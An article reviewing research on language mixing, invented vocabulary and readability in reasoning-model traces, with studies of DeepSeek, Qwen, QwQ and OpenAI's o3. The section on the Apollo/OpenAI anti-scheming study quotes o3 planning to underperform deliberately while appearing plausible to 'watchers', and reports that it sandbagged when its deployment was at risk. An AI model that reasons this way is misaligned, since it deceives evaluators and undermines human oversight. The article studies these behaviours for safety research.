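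| Model | Where reinforcement learning started | What the developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model | Poor readability, occasional English–Chinese mixing |
| DeepSeek's 7B test, no language reward | Model already taught to reason | Mixing that increased with training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Model taught with readable solutions | Some chaotic text after the first stage, frequent mixing in the second |
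| QwQ-32B-Preview | Not stated in the model card | Mixing, sudden switches, circular reasoning |
| Magistral, early runs | Instruction-following model for the final Medium version; not stated for the early runs | Frequent mixing of three languages, still coherent |
| Kimi k1.5 | Model taught with checked long solutions | Long answers, then a second round to shorten them |

### Outcome training, bilingual data, or both

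Developers' reports are better evidence that something happened than of why it happened. DeepSeek and Mistral could each read everything their models wrote, and they agree that language mixing appears when nothing is done to restrain it. But they describe how often with words like "occasionally" and "frequently", which can't be compared between companies. They also had reasons to report some faults and not others. DeepSeek says its work on cold-start data was mainly product-driven, and users notice a burst of Chinese immediately. Developers who weren't looking for words used with new meanings would have nothing to report about them.

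The models also differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek changed the starting data, the rewards and the mix of questions. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, also affects how sensible the text looks. DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 for R1's second stage because higher values produced incoherent text, and Mistral saw incoherence above 1. DeepSeek used a temperature of 1 both to train R1-Zero and to sample its traces for the cold-start data. Some of the traces' poor readability may have come from that setting rather than from what the model learned.

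Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to peer reviewers by toning down its humanlike descriptions of the model and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data. The revised paper still did not include the missing frequencies.

Language mixing probably comes from both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model can only switch into a language it learned in pretraining, and the languages that appear are ones the base models knew. But this doesn't explain why mixing increased during training in DeepSeek's 7B test, after the model had imitated reasoning with the mixed traces filtered out. Outcome rewards must have either favoured mixing or failed to suppress it. DeepSeek leans towards the view that mixing has a benefit. It suggests that DeepSeek-R1 may reason in English on questions in other languages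 because its base model gets better results in English and Chinese, and that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "current human priors". DeepSeek reports no test of either idea, and chance drift would also fit the 7B result.

None of these developers reports the experiments that would separate the causes. One would apply the same outcome rewards to a model that had learned only one language, to see whether its traces still become unreadable. Another would train a bilingual model for just as long by imitation alone and count how often it switches languages.

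## Measurements and tests of language mixing

Outside researchers have since measured the language mixing that DeepSeek and Mistral described only loosely. Some have also forced models to reason in one language, or pushed them into another, and tested their accuracy. Keeping a model to one language raised accuracy in some of these tests and lowered it in others.

### Counting languages line by line

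Wang and colleagues count as mixing any reasoning in a language other than the question's. Their measure uses fastText, a program that identifies the language of a piece of text, to label each line of a trace. They average each language's share of the lines over a whole set of traces, then compute the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is one language's share, and the sum runs over all the languages. If the traces are 50% English, 20% French and 30% Chinese, the three terms are 0.500, 0.464 and 0.521, which add up to about 1.49 bits. Traces in a single language score 0, and an even three-way split scores 1.58.

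The measure misses some things that matter to readers. A model that reasons entirely in English about every Hindi question scores 0, although a reader who knows only Hindi can't follow any of it. Because the averaging comes first, a model that writes half its traces in English and half in Chinese scores 1 bit, the same as a model that switches between the two on every line. An English line containing a single Chinese word will usually still be labelled English, so scattered foreign words would barely affect the score.

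Wang and colleagues studied language mixing in Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions. The questions were in 15 languages and included logic puzzles at seven levels of difficulty and questions from 18 subjects. The models mixed languages more on harder questions and in technical subjects. Their answers tended to be in the question's language even when their reasoning had switched to another, so a user who sees only the answer may not notice the mixing.

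The distilled models mixed languages more than the models they started from. For the 70-billion-parameter pair, entropy rose from 0.07 before distillation to 0.23 after. If only two languages were involved, the share of lines in the second language would have risen from under 1% to almost 4%. Distillation involves no outcome reward, and DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language traces out of the examples. The most likely explanation is that the examples taught the models to reason at length in both English and Chinese, and the models then did so regardless of the question's language. More mixing in a reasoning model therefore doesn't prove that outcome rewards caused it.

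### Mixing before and after outcome training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tried to find when in training language mixing starts. They gave ten models MATH500, a set of 500 school and early undergraduate mathematics problems, in both English and Chinese. A program removed the formulas from the text, since the letters in an equation don't belong to either language, and recorded every switch between Chinese and English.

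On the English questions, the program found no language mixing by DeepSeek-R1-Zero or DeepSeek-R1, and it found mixing by QwQ-32B-Preview on three of the 500 questions (0.6%). The models mixed languages far more on the Chinese questions, nearly always by switching into English.

| Model | Last kind of training | Chinese questions with a switch | Switches per question | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
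| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human ratings | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human ratings | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
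| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards trigger language mixing. The Qwen rows support this, as mixing rose from 8.8% to 77.4%. The DeepSeek rows are much less clear. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to outcome rewards, so it should show the effect best, yet it mixed languages on only slightly more questions than DeepSeek-V3 and on far fewer than the base model. The paper discounts the base model's figure because that model rambled and often failed to stop. DeepSeek-R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero, although DeepSeek had rewarded it for staying in one language.

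This result conflicts with DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from their use of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, while DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's traces at a temperature of 1. If so, many of the switches DeepSeek saw were not the most probable continuation. R1-Zero also had about twice R1's share of non-Chinese text but far fewer switches, so it must have stayed in English longer each time it left Chinese.

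Following one model through training gives better evidence. Li and colleagues used saved versions from Tina, an open project that had applied GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had each version answer English MATH500 problems and compared mixed-language responses with single-language ones.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
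|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Mixed responses scored higher in the first four rows, so GRPO should increase mixing. The paper describes the advantage as consistent, but single-language responses did better at step 1,200. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests about 64 responses per version and only about nine in a single language at that step. Even with samples this small, the rise in mixing is clear, as training with an outcome reward raised it from a quarter of a small model's responses to all of them, on questions written in English.

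In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They rewarded right answers and correct formatting. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and Chinese words gradually appeared in the reasoning over the first 1,800 steps, although every training puzzle was in English. Xie and colleagues speculate that some Chinese tokens put the model into internal states that happen to lead to higher reward.

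Language mixing grew under outcome rewards in three runs, including DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter test. All three started from Qwen models, which Alibaba trained heavily on both Chinese and English, so they don't show whether mixing would also grow in a model trained on little Chinese.

### Blocking a language

To test whether mixing helps, researchers have to change it without changing the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues did this by blocking scripts, or writing systems. At each step of the reasoning, their software set the probability of every token outside the permitted scripts to zero, and the model picked from the rest.

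On Hindi questions, average accuracy was 35% when the models reasoned freely, 59% when they could use only the Latin alphabet, and 5% when they could use only Hindi's own script. The reasoning that Hindi speakers could read therefore usually led to wrong answers. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions also rose sharply when the models had to reason in a different script from the question's, while accuracy on English, French and Chinese questions fell. The paper gives no significance tests, though the 24-point gain on Hindi questions is large.

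Li and colleagues applied a similar block to QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that mixed languages most in their counts. They stopped it from writing English when it answered Chinese questions, but left formulas unrestricted. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91% to 85% (paired t-test, p = 0.0017). On a second set, 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese.

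The MATH500 loss may not reflect only the value of mixing, because restricting a model to one language can itself cause errors. Suppose that at the start of a sentence the model gives English words a total probability of 95%, Chinese words 4% and Hindi words 1%, with 0.6% on one particular Hindi word. If the software permits only Hindi, that word's probability rises to 60%, so a word the model would have written about once in 170 attempts becomes its most likely choice. Each later word then has to follow text that the model would almost never have produced. Its training, from both human text and rewards, mostly involved other text. Errors can build up even if Hindi is no worse than English as a language for reasoning.

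The same thing happens on a smaller scale with QwQ. One of its Chinese traces switches to English to describe a division as "undefined". Under the block, the model must produce a Chinese equivalent and then continue from a sentence it would not otherwise have generated. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may reduce performance by itself.

The gains in accuracy are more informative than the loss, because unfamiliar text can lower accuracy but is unlikely to raise it. The Hindi gain shows that the models chose their language poorly when free to choose, and the gain on the Chinese examination problems shows the same for QwQ, which kept switching to English where it didn't help. The 5.6-point loss is weaker evidence because it is unclear how much of it comes from losing English and how much from the block itself.

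Methods gentler than blocking tokens also lower accuracy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models told to think in Bengali or Yoruba complied less than 20% of the time. Forcing the trace into Yoruba with a prompt trick made compliance very high but substantially lowered accuracy. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), fine-tuning on 100 to 250 examples greatly improved the match between the trace and the user's language, but accuracy still fell markedly. That may be too few examples to make a language familiar, so the result doesn't show how well a model could reason in it after much more training.

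### Choosing when to switch

Li and colleagues also sorted QwQ-32B-Preview's language switches into four patterns. The most common was to insert a short phrase from the other language, often because it was more exact or took fewer tokens. "Undefined" is one token, while the two Chinese alternatives take two each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which it may have picked up from fine-tuning examples.

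In the fourth pattern, the model switched languages completely when it got stuck. This looks like an instance of one cause 1a3orn proposed, clearing away a stale line of thought. But it mostly happened on difficult problems, and the model often failed to solve them even after switching.

If some language switches help and others hurt, a system that can tell them apart should outperform both unrestricted mixing and a ban on mixing. To build one, Li and colleagues ran the model with and without a switch at particular points in its reasoning. They labelled a switch helpful if it turned a wrong final answer into a right one, harmful if it did the reverse, and neutral if the outcome stayed the same. They also added artificial switches at points where Chinese and English were about equally likely. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict these labels from the model's internal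 activations. On new problems, the probe could block a switch it predicted would be harmful or force one it predicted would be helpful.

Of the 8,729 training examples from MATH500, 7,688 (about 88%) were labeled neutral, meaning that the language switch made no difference to whether the answer was right. Another 591 were labeled helpful and 450 harmful. Li and colleagues describe mixing as a deliberate strategy for reasoning, but these counts are at least as consistent with a habit that occasionally affects whether the answer is right.

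Over five random divisions of the data, the probe raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on the examination problems (standard deviation 2.12). A fifth of each set served as the test, so the gains amount to between one and two problems out of 100 on MATH500 and less than one out of about 24 on the examination problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a probe trained on MATH500 did not improve accuracy, and one trained on the examination problems raised it by 3.33 points, which is one problem. The gains are encouraging because the model learned no new mathematics, but their size is very uncertain.

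### Comparing mixed traces with unmixed ones

Other researchers have examined whether traces that mix languages are correct more often, without intervening on the models. Xie and colleagues compared rewards for their puzzle-solving model's responses and found that those containing certain words from other languages generally scored lower. They concluded that mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability" and recommended penalizing it.

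The comparison does not show that the foreign words caused the errors. Wang and colleagues found more mixing on harder questions, where models also make more mistakes, so mixed traces would score worse even if the mixing were harmless. Xie and colleagues don't report comparing responses to puzzles of equal difficulty. They also found that responses containing "recheck" scored lower, and said the word probably signals a model's uncertainty. Switching to Chinese could also signal uncertainty, particularly if models change language when they get stuck. The Tina comparison is better protected against this because it measured each response against others in its group.

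The largest study of this kind is *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), which uses the linguists' term code-switching. Lin and Jurgens collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. The models reasoned mainly in English on most non-English questions, but tended to reason mainly in Chinese on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai. They often switched to translate the question into a language they knew better, or to quote it in the original.

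The main analysis covered 80,532 responses in seven languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. A statistical model estimated how features of the trace related to a correct answer, with adjustments meant to remove differences between models, languages and questions. The last column below shows the effect of each coefficient on a response that otherwise had a 50% chance of being correct. For the four features measured on a scale, this is the effect of an increase of one standard deviation.

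| Feature of the trace | Coefficient (log odds) | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly English, rather than mainly the question's language | +0.43 | 61% |
| Foreign words used with the right meaning | +0.18 | 54% |
| Languages in more equal proportions | +0.18 | 54% |
| Frequent switching from word to word | −0.10 | 48% |
| Smooth, natural-sounding mixture | −0.07 | 48% |

A trace can contain equal amounts of two languages without switching often between them. For example, a 200-word trace could be half Hindi and half English. If all the Hindi comes first, there is one switch, and the switch density is 1/199, or about 0.005. If the languages alternate word by word, the density is 1. Language balance is at its maximum in both cases. Long stretches in each language seem better than frequent switching.

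The result on smoothness is odd, and it matters because a smooth mixture is presumably easier to read. Lin and Jurgens found that reasoning about Burmese questions was fluent but often used the wrong words. Another language model scored both qualities on a three-point scale, and its fluency scores correlated only moderately (0.45) with existing ratings. The effect is small enough that scoring errors could matter.

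Lin and Jurgens also tried to teach models to switch languages better. Training on examples of mixed-language reasoning, whether from a strong multilingual model or spliced together at random, changed the models' habits very little. Training them to translate ordinary sentences into English, with no reasoning involved, had a much larger effect. It made their foreign words more accurate and their switching less dense, and it raised accuracy in the four languages with the least training data by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1). Translation skill therefore seems to explain part of what looks like skill at mixing languages.

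### Why the findings can all be true

How much a model gains from language mixing depends largely on which languages it has learned to reason in. One of Lin and Jurgens's models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answered 69% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly in English before any further training, compared with 46% in Hindi and 26% in Amharic, which is about chance. Switching to English on a Hindi question lets the model use its stronger English reasoning. The best Hindi result in Wang and colleagues' test came from such a switch, which they count as mixing even if the whole trace is in English. QwQ, by contrast, was about equally accurate on MATH500 in English and Chinese, so any gain from mixing there has to come from individual phrases and is much smaller.

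The effect of language mixing also depends on the task. MATH500 was written in English and translated into Chinese by Li and colleagues. Its problems and vocabulary probably appear mostly in English in the pretraining data, while Chinese examination problems appear mostly in Chinese. The same model tended to switch into English on both sets, which helped it on MATH500 and hurt it on the examination problems. Xie and colleagues' puzzles were in English and needed almost no specialised vocabulary, so Chinese words were of little use.

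Xie and colleagues, like Lin and Jurgens, measured whether mixed traces tend to be correct. Blocking a script measures how one model performs without an option it is used to having. Neither method shows how well a model would reason if it had used one language throughout its training. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward comes closer to testing this, because the model trains under the restriction.

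The useful test for readability would train two copies of a model on the same problems for the same length of time, with only one free to switch languages, and then compare their accuracy in each language. Researchers are still planning more careful tests that isolate the effect of the trace's language. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for a study that pairs the same questions across languages, notes that experiments on models' internal layers do not identify how an assigned reasoning language affects correctness.

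## Odd vocabulary and clipped notes in frontier models: reports from people who read the traces

Detecting when an English word in a trace has lost its usual meaning is harder to automate than counting Chinese characters. Most of the evidence for such shifts comes from a few people who have read raw traces from OpenAI's models, especially o3.

The main study is Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers ran 26 tests for covert misbehaviour such as lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, and read the traces to find out why models broke rules. They report that the models sometimes wrote in a "dialect" of non-standard terms, and that traces could run for many pages without reaching a clear conclusion. Bronson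 Schoen, the paper's first author, said in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that checking whether traces had innocent interpretations was probably the slowest part of the work.

### How often the words appear

The researchers identified the odd words by comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in general web text from 2017 and picking out the extreme outliers. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, a news report on the paper, lists "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" among these outliers. A commenter on the forum post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* reads the paper's chart as showing "overshadow" appearing in the traces up to 60,000 times as often as in web text.

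A ratio that large is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If "overshadow" appears once in 5 million words of web text, 60,000 times that rate would be 12 times in every 1,000 words. If it appears once in 50 million words, the same ratio would be about once in 800 words. A direct rate is available for one word, "Redwood", apparently from the name of the safety organisation Redwood Research. It appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens in some tests, or about once in 2,900 tokens.

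Web text is also a crude baseline, since a trace about chemistry will use chemical terms more often than web text does without being odd. Comparing versions of the same model avoids this problem. Schoen says that the words started at rates close to those in web text and rose sharply over capability training, the long stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model better at tasks. The researchers counted per reasoning token, so longer traces alone don't explain the rise. Consistent with the counts for "marinade", the words were more common on science questions than on the tests for misbehaviour, so concealment is an unlikely cause.

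This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning changed the wording of a frontier model. But nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained by imitation for as long, and OpenAI does not disclose everything it rewarded.

### Reading the words in context

Some of the odd words are easy to follow, such as o3's "watchers". In the excerpt that 1a3orn reproduces, the model plans to hand in deliberately poor predictions while looking honest, and writes "we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests".

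Another excerpt, from the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), is only partly readable. A version of o3 had learned that a score above 50% on a test would stop its deployment, and it was working out what the testers wanted. It wrote "Some cunning maybe produce 20% etc.", which seems to mean that a model failing on purpose might score about 20%. A few lines later it wrote "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". The part after the colon clearly means that an ordinary model would score well, so a low score would look deliberate. The ordinary meanings of the words in "overshadow parted illusions" don't combine into a statement. From its position, the phrase may mean something like "but there's a snag", and the argument reads the same without it.

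The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, read aloud part of a trace from a test in which the model filled in a survey about upgrades for its future versions. The model recalled "tasks about illusions of survey to choose capabilities for overshadowing illusions". "Survey to choose capabilities" describes the test. The first "illusions" could mean that such surveys are make-believe, but the second has no obvious meaning. The transcript is automatic, so transcription errors could explain some of the odd wording.

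The last example has no clear interpretation. After a clear clause about whether the testers would rely only on the model's own tests, o3 continued "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", then repeated some of these words more than ten times. In another trace, it ended a similar run by writing "Ok I'm going insane", then finished the task in fairly plain English.

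Schoen estimates that the odd words make good sense about a third of the time. The researchers first tried to build a dictionary with one meaning per word, but the meanings changed too much with context. Schoen also admits that the uses that seem to make sense are the ones closest to ordinary English, so a consistent but unusual meaning would be easy to miss. The estimate is one expert's informal impression. A stronger test would have several readers interpret the same passages separately and measure how often they agree.

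| Word | Suggested sense | How steady the sense is |
|---|---|---|
| watchers | People or systems checking the model | Fairly steady, according to The Decoder |
| cunning, fudge | Bending or breaking a rule | Fairly steady, according to The Decoder |
| craft | Compose the text that will go into the answer | Common across several generations of models, according to Schoen |
| myself | The model as it reasons, as opposed to the ChatGPT that answers | Schoen's best guess |
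| Redwood | Almost anything to do with AI safety or testing | Loose |
| illusions | Sometimes a false appearance | Shifts with the context |
| overshadow | None that holds | Shifts with the context |

### Ordinary words that changed meaning

In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario. They studied o3 during capability training, before any safety training, and released traces from a late version.

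They tracked four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", across five tests. The words were rare early in training, then became more common and more often referred to something outside the scenario. Schoen explains that "scoreboard" might at first mean the part of the task that checks an answer, and later whatever judges the model's behaviour as a whole. A language model sorted the uses, so the exact shares depend on how it interpreted ambiguous words.

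These are repurposed words in the strict sense, and they were much harder to find than "marinade". Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot them.

The released excerpts are odd but mostly readable. In one, the model had been told not to use code for a calculation and was considering whether anyone would notice. It wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation", where "vantage" probably means a view or record. In another, it had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had already submitted in private, and set out to choose whichever answers would "maximize final reward". The next sentence contains the unrelated aside "(makes illusions)", but the incriminating part is in plain English, and a monitor could catch it.

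Familiar words could also be ambiguous. The model used "evaluation" and "training environment" almost interchangeably, so the researchers struggled to tell even whether it thought it was being tested. Schoen says in the *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* discussion that a trace is often "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted. In some tests of deliberate underperformance, the model gave five or more reasons in over half the cases. To find out more, the researchers had to vary the stakes, and they found that the model underperformed only when its own deployment or capabilities were at risk.

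### Whether safety training added the repetition

Outcome rewards may not have produced the strangest passages. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the model's capability training was followed by deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In the version used in the joint study, which Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the model first learns from worked examples that include the reasoning, then gets rewards that depend only on its actions. The first stage therefore puts direct pressure on the wording of the trace.

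Schoen argues in the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* that this safety stage largely caused strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Traces from before that stage had far fewer of these repeated phrases, but they already contained odd terms and shifting meanings. If Schoen is right, capability training changed the vocabulary and supervised safety training added most of the repetition.

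The blogger nostalgebraist, who has argued at length with Schoen about these traces, agrees that the loops are probably useless. One o3 trace repeated the same 14-word phrase 14 times. But nostalgebraist finds even the earlier o3 traces much harder to read than those of any other model, so o3's traces would still be unusually hard to read without the loops.

The claim about safety training is plausible but thinly documented. It rests on comparing a small number of released traces, without published counts of repeated phrases before and after the safety stage. OpenAI hasn't said what the supervised examples looked like. If they were o3's own traces, training on them could have reinforced the model's verbal tics, much as DeepSeek's distilled models mixed languages more after imitating another model. Supervised training doesn't always have this effect. A reader of the Apollo paper's appendix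 noted that unusual words became less frequent after the experimental anti-scheming training, which used the same two-stage method.

In the interview, Schoen's best guess is that some words get repeated a lot during capability training and that the model sometimes learns a use for them. If so, at least some of the repetition starts before the safety stage.

### Clipped notes

Some of o3's wording is clipped as well as odd, as in "Some cunning maybe produce 20% etc." Schoen compares the traces to the shorthand notes people write for themselves on their phones.

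Schoen reports a different pattern in OpenAI's traces from GPT-5 on. An empty pair of quotation marks replaces the last word of a sentence, as if someone wrote "but we need to keep in mind" and stopped. This hurts readability more than a missing "the" because the missing word is often the point of the sentence. More recent traces also contain one-word verdicts such as "Gloom" when the model has found no solution. Two published traces from GPT-5.2 have none of o3's strange words, though a commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* thought their style still resembled o3's.

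OpenAI's published solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, written by an experimental model, are similarly terse. They are finished answers rather than traces, so they show that a note-like style can appear in text meant for other people, but not how the model reasoned.

DeepSeek V3.2's traces are public, so anyone can inspect the clipping in them. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* gave the model puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The traces began in nearly complete sentences and grew terser as they went on. Forms of "to be" became rarer, and more commas and full stops had no space after them. The obvious explanation is that the model was saving tokens, because DeepSeek had trained it with a length penalty.

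The post's author found that the abbreviations saved no tokens. "Dog" is one token, while the model's "Dg" is two, and a 92-token passage came to 89 tokens when the author spelled out the words. The author concludes that the model was imitating the way people write quick notes. A Chinese phrase in another trace supports this, as it contained a wrong character that is pronounced the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound.

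The token count is good evidence against the model having invented a new code, but it covers only the abbreviations. Dropping "is" and "the" does save tokens, so the length penalty could still have encouraged this. The model may also have drawn on human shorthand because the penalty made it advantageous. To separate the penalty's effect from the influence of human shorthand, DeepSeek would have to train the same model without the penalty.

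A length penalty is a poor explanation for o3's vocabulary. Labenz points out in the interview that the models repeat questions and instructions word for word, which a strong length penalty should remove first. Schoen thinks the traces had plenty of room for extra words, and that nothing pushed the wording back towards standard English.

### The contrast with Claude

People who read traces from several companies generally describe those of Anthropic's Claude models as ordinary, well-formed English, with few of o3's private terms and little of its clipped grammar. Researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's training has put pressure on the traces, sometimes by accident.

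They also disagree about how unusual Claude is. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, one researcher named DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 as other models with strange traces and thought Anthropic's were the only exception. Nostalgebraist sees o3 as the outlier and says that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families write much closer to ordinary English. Both judgements come from personal reading, and they could easily differ if the two people read different models on different tasks.

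The text on a user's screen may not be the raw trace, which also weakens the comparison. In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a user asks why Claude's reasoning is so readable, and the first person to reply says that a second model has summarised it. Anthropic said that for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 it summarised only especially long traces, about 5% of all traces. Odd wording would have had the most room to develop in those long traces, so summarising even a small share could make Claude's reasoning look tidier than it is.

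Schoen reports user complaints that, in long sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable both rely on names and phrases they have invented. These complaints may be about the text users see rather than the reasoning behind it.

### Access, selection and missing context

Few outsiders can check any of this for o3, because OpenAI decides which raw traces to release. Apollo could read them because it was working with OpenAI. Labenz introduced Schoen as someone who may have read as much raw reasoning from frontier models as anyone in the world, so much of what the public knows about these traces depends on one person's reading. In 2026, researchers used a trick, since blocked, to extract traces from several companies' models. This let outsiders read traces that the companies hadn't selected, though they weren't a random sample.

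*The Unintelligibility Is Ours* suggests that the published o3 examples may be the strangest one in a thousand. A commenter replied with the frequencies of "overshadow" and "Redwood", and the author conceded that the odd words were very common. Schoen added that the Apollo paper nearly always paired its chosen examples with random ones. The frequency counts show that the odd words are common, but not how often a whole passage is unreadable. They also don't distinguish an "overshadow" that a reader can skip from one needed to follow the argument, which does much more harm.

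Some of the confusion also comes from the tests. The prompt for the survey about upgrades mentioned a "layer deployment", apparently a slip for "later", and the model spent part of its trace trying to make sense of it. The same trace contains the phrase "aid illusions tasks". "Aid" came from the name of a software framework that the researchers had copied into the test to make it realistic, but someone reading the trace without the prompt would take it for more private vocabulary.

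Even when they have the prompt, readers can disagree about how much a trace shows. OpenAI's follow-up included a long, tangled trace in which o3 wrongly denied that a question was part of its developers' oversight. Nostalgebraist's *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) uses this trace as a main piece of evidence against the idea of metagaming. Nostalgebraist argues that any capable model will reason about where its input came from, and that the researchers had treated this as a fault. Schoen replied that the post made the most confusing trace look typical, but conceded that OpenAI's write-up should have explained why it included the trace.

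## Scoring the readability of traces, and a result that did not replicate

Measuring how often whole passages make no sense requires grading thousands of traces, so researchers usually use a second language model as the judge. They give it a question, a trace and a written scale, and it returns a score.

### Grading with a judge

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a prompt for scoring legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. It includes graded example answers to a question asking for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete proof in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it leaves out the steps before it. In another example, the writer is swimming in a lake, sees the sums in the shapes of clouds and hears a bird sing about the number 5. That answer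 gets 2 on both scales, partly because a reader can't be sure that the model is doing mathematics.

To test the judge, they damaged good traces by encoding some of the text, replacing words with random ones while keeping the grammar, changing language every few words, or imitating the style that the Apollo study had found in OpenAI's models. Undamaged traces scored close to 100% of the maximum, and traces with damaged wording scored between 0 and 50%. Because all of this damage was heavy, the test doesn't show whether the judge would notice half a dozen repurposed words on an otherwise normal page.

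They then scored five models, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and again with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Legibility, Pro as judge | Legibility, Flash as judge | Coverage, Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

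A model can average this high and still produce a fair number of flawed traces, though Emmons and colleagues consider the differences mostly negligible. If every imperfect trace scored 3 out of 4, about 3 in 100 of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 11 in 100 of Qwen3's were imperfect with Pro as the judge. With Flash, the figures are about 9 and 26 in 100, more than double for both models. No trace in the main run scored below 2. The judge mostly flagged circular or convoluted reasoning, and mentioned foreign text only for DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes switched to Chinese.

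The scores cover only hard questions that the models answered correctly. Emmons and colleagues excluded wrong answers because, when a question is too hard for a model, it may write a confused trace that reflects its ability more than its readability. But if unreadable text tends to come with wrong answers, this filter removes most of it before the judge scores the traces.

Other prompts define unreadable text differently. *CLORE* (2026), which presents a method for more efficient reasoning, has three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate what percentage of a response is "illegible or task-irrelevant", then averages their estimates to reduce the bias of any one model. This definition counts a clear English digression as heavily as corrupted text, whereas the Google DeepMind scale tolerates digressions. The *CLORE* definition also doesn't mention language, so the German proof might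 pass.

Averaging several judges doesn't help if they all overlook the same things. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to judge whether 60 pairs of English and Chinese traces reasoned in the same way. It agreed with the human consensus less than the human annotators agreed with one another (0.576 against 0.633). In one pair, one trace answered a multiple-choice question by eliminating every alternative, and the other went straight to the answer. The annotators all called the traces substantially different, but GPT-5.6 called them the same. A judge that overlooks missing steps when comparing arguments may also overlook them when grading readability.

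A judge can also follow a trace without knowing which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen models 50 times from every step of their own traces and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one trace, two similar sentences both suggested that the model might have made an error, but the first had no effect on that chance, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable judges that read the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

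### DeepSeek-R1 on two hosts

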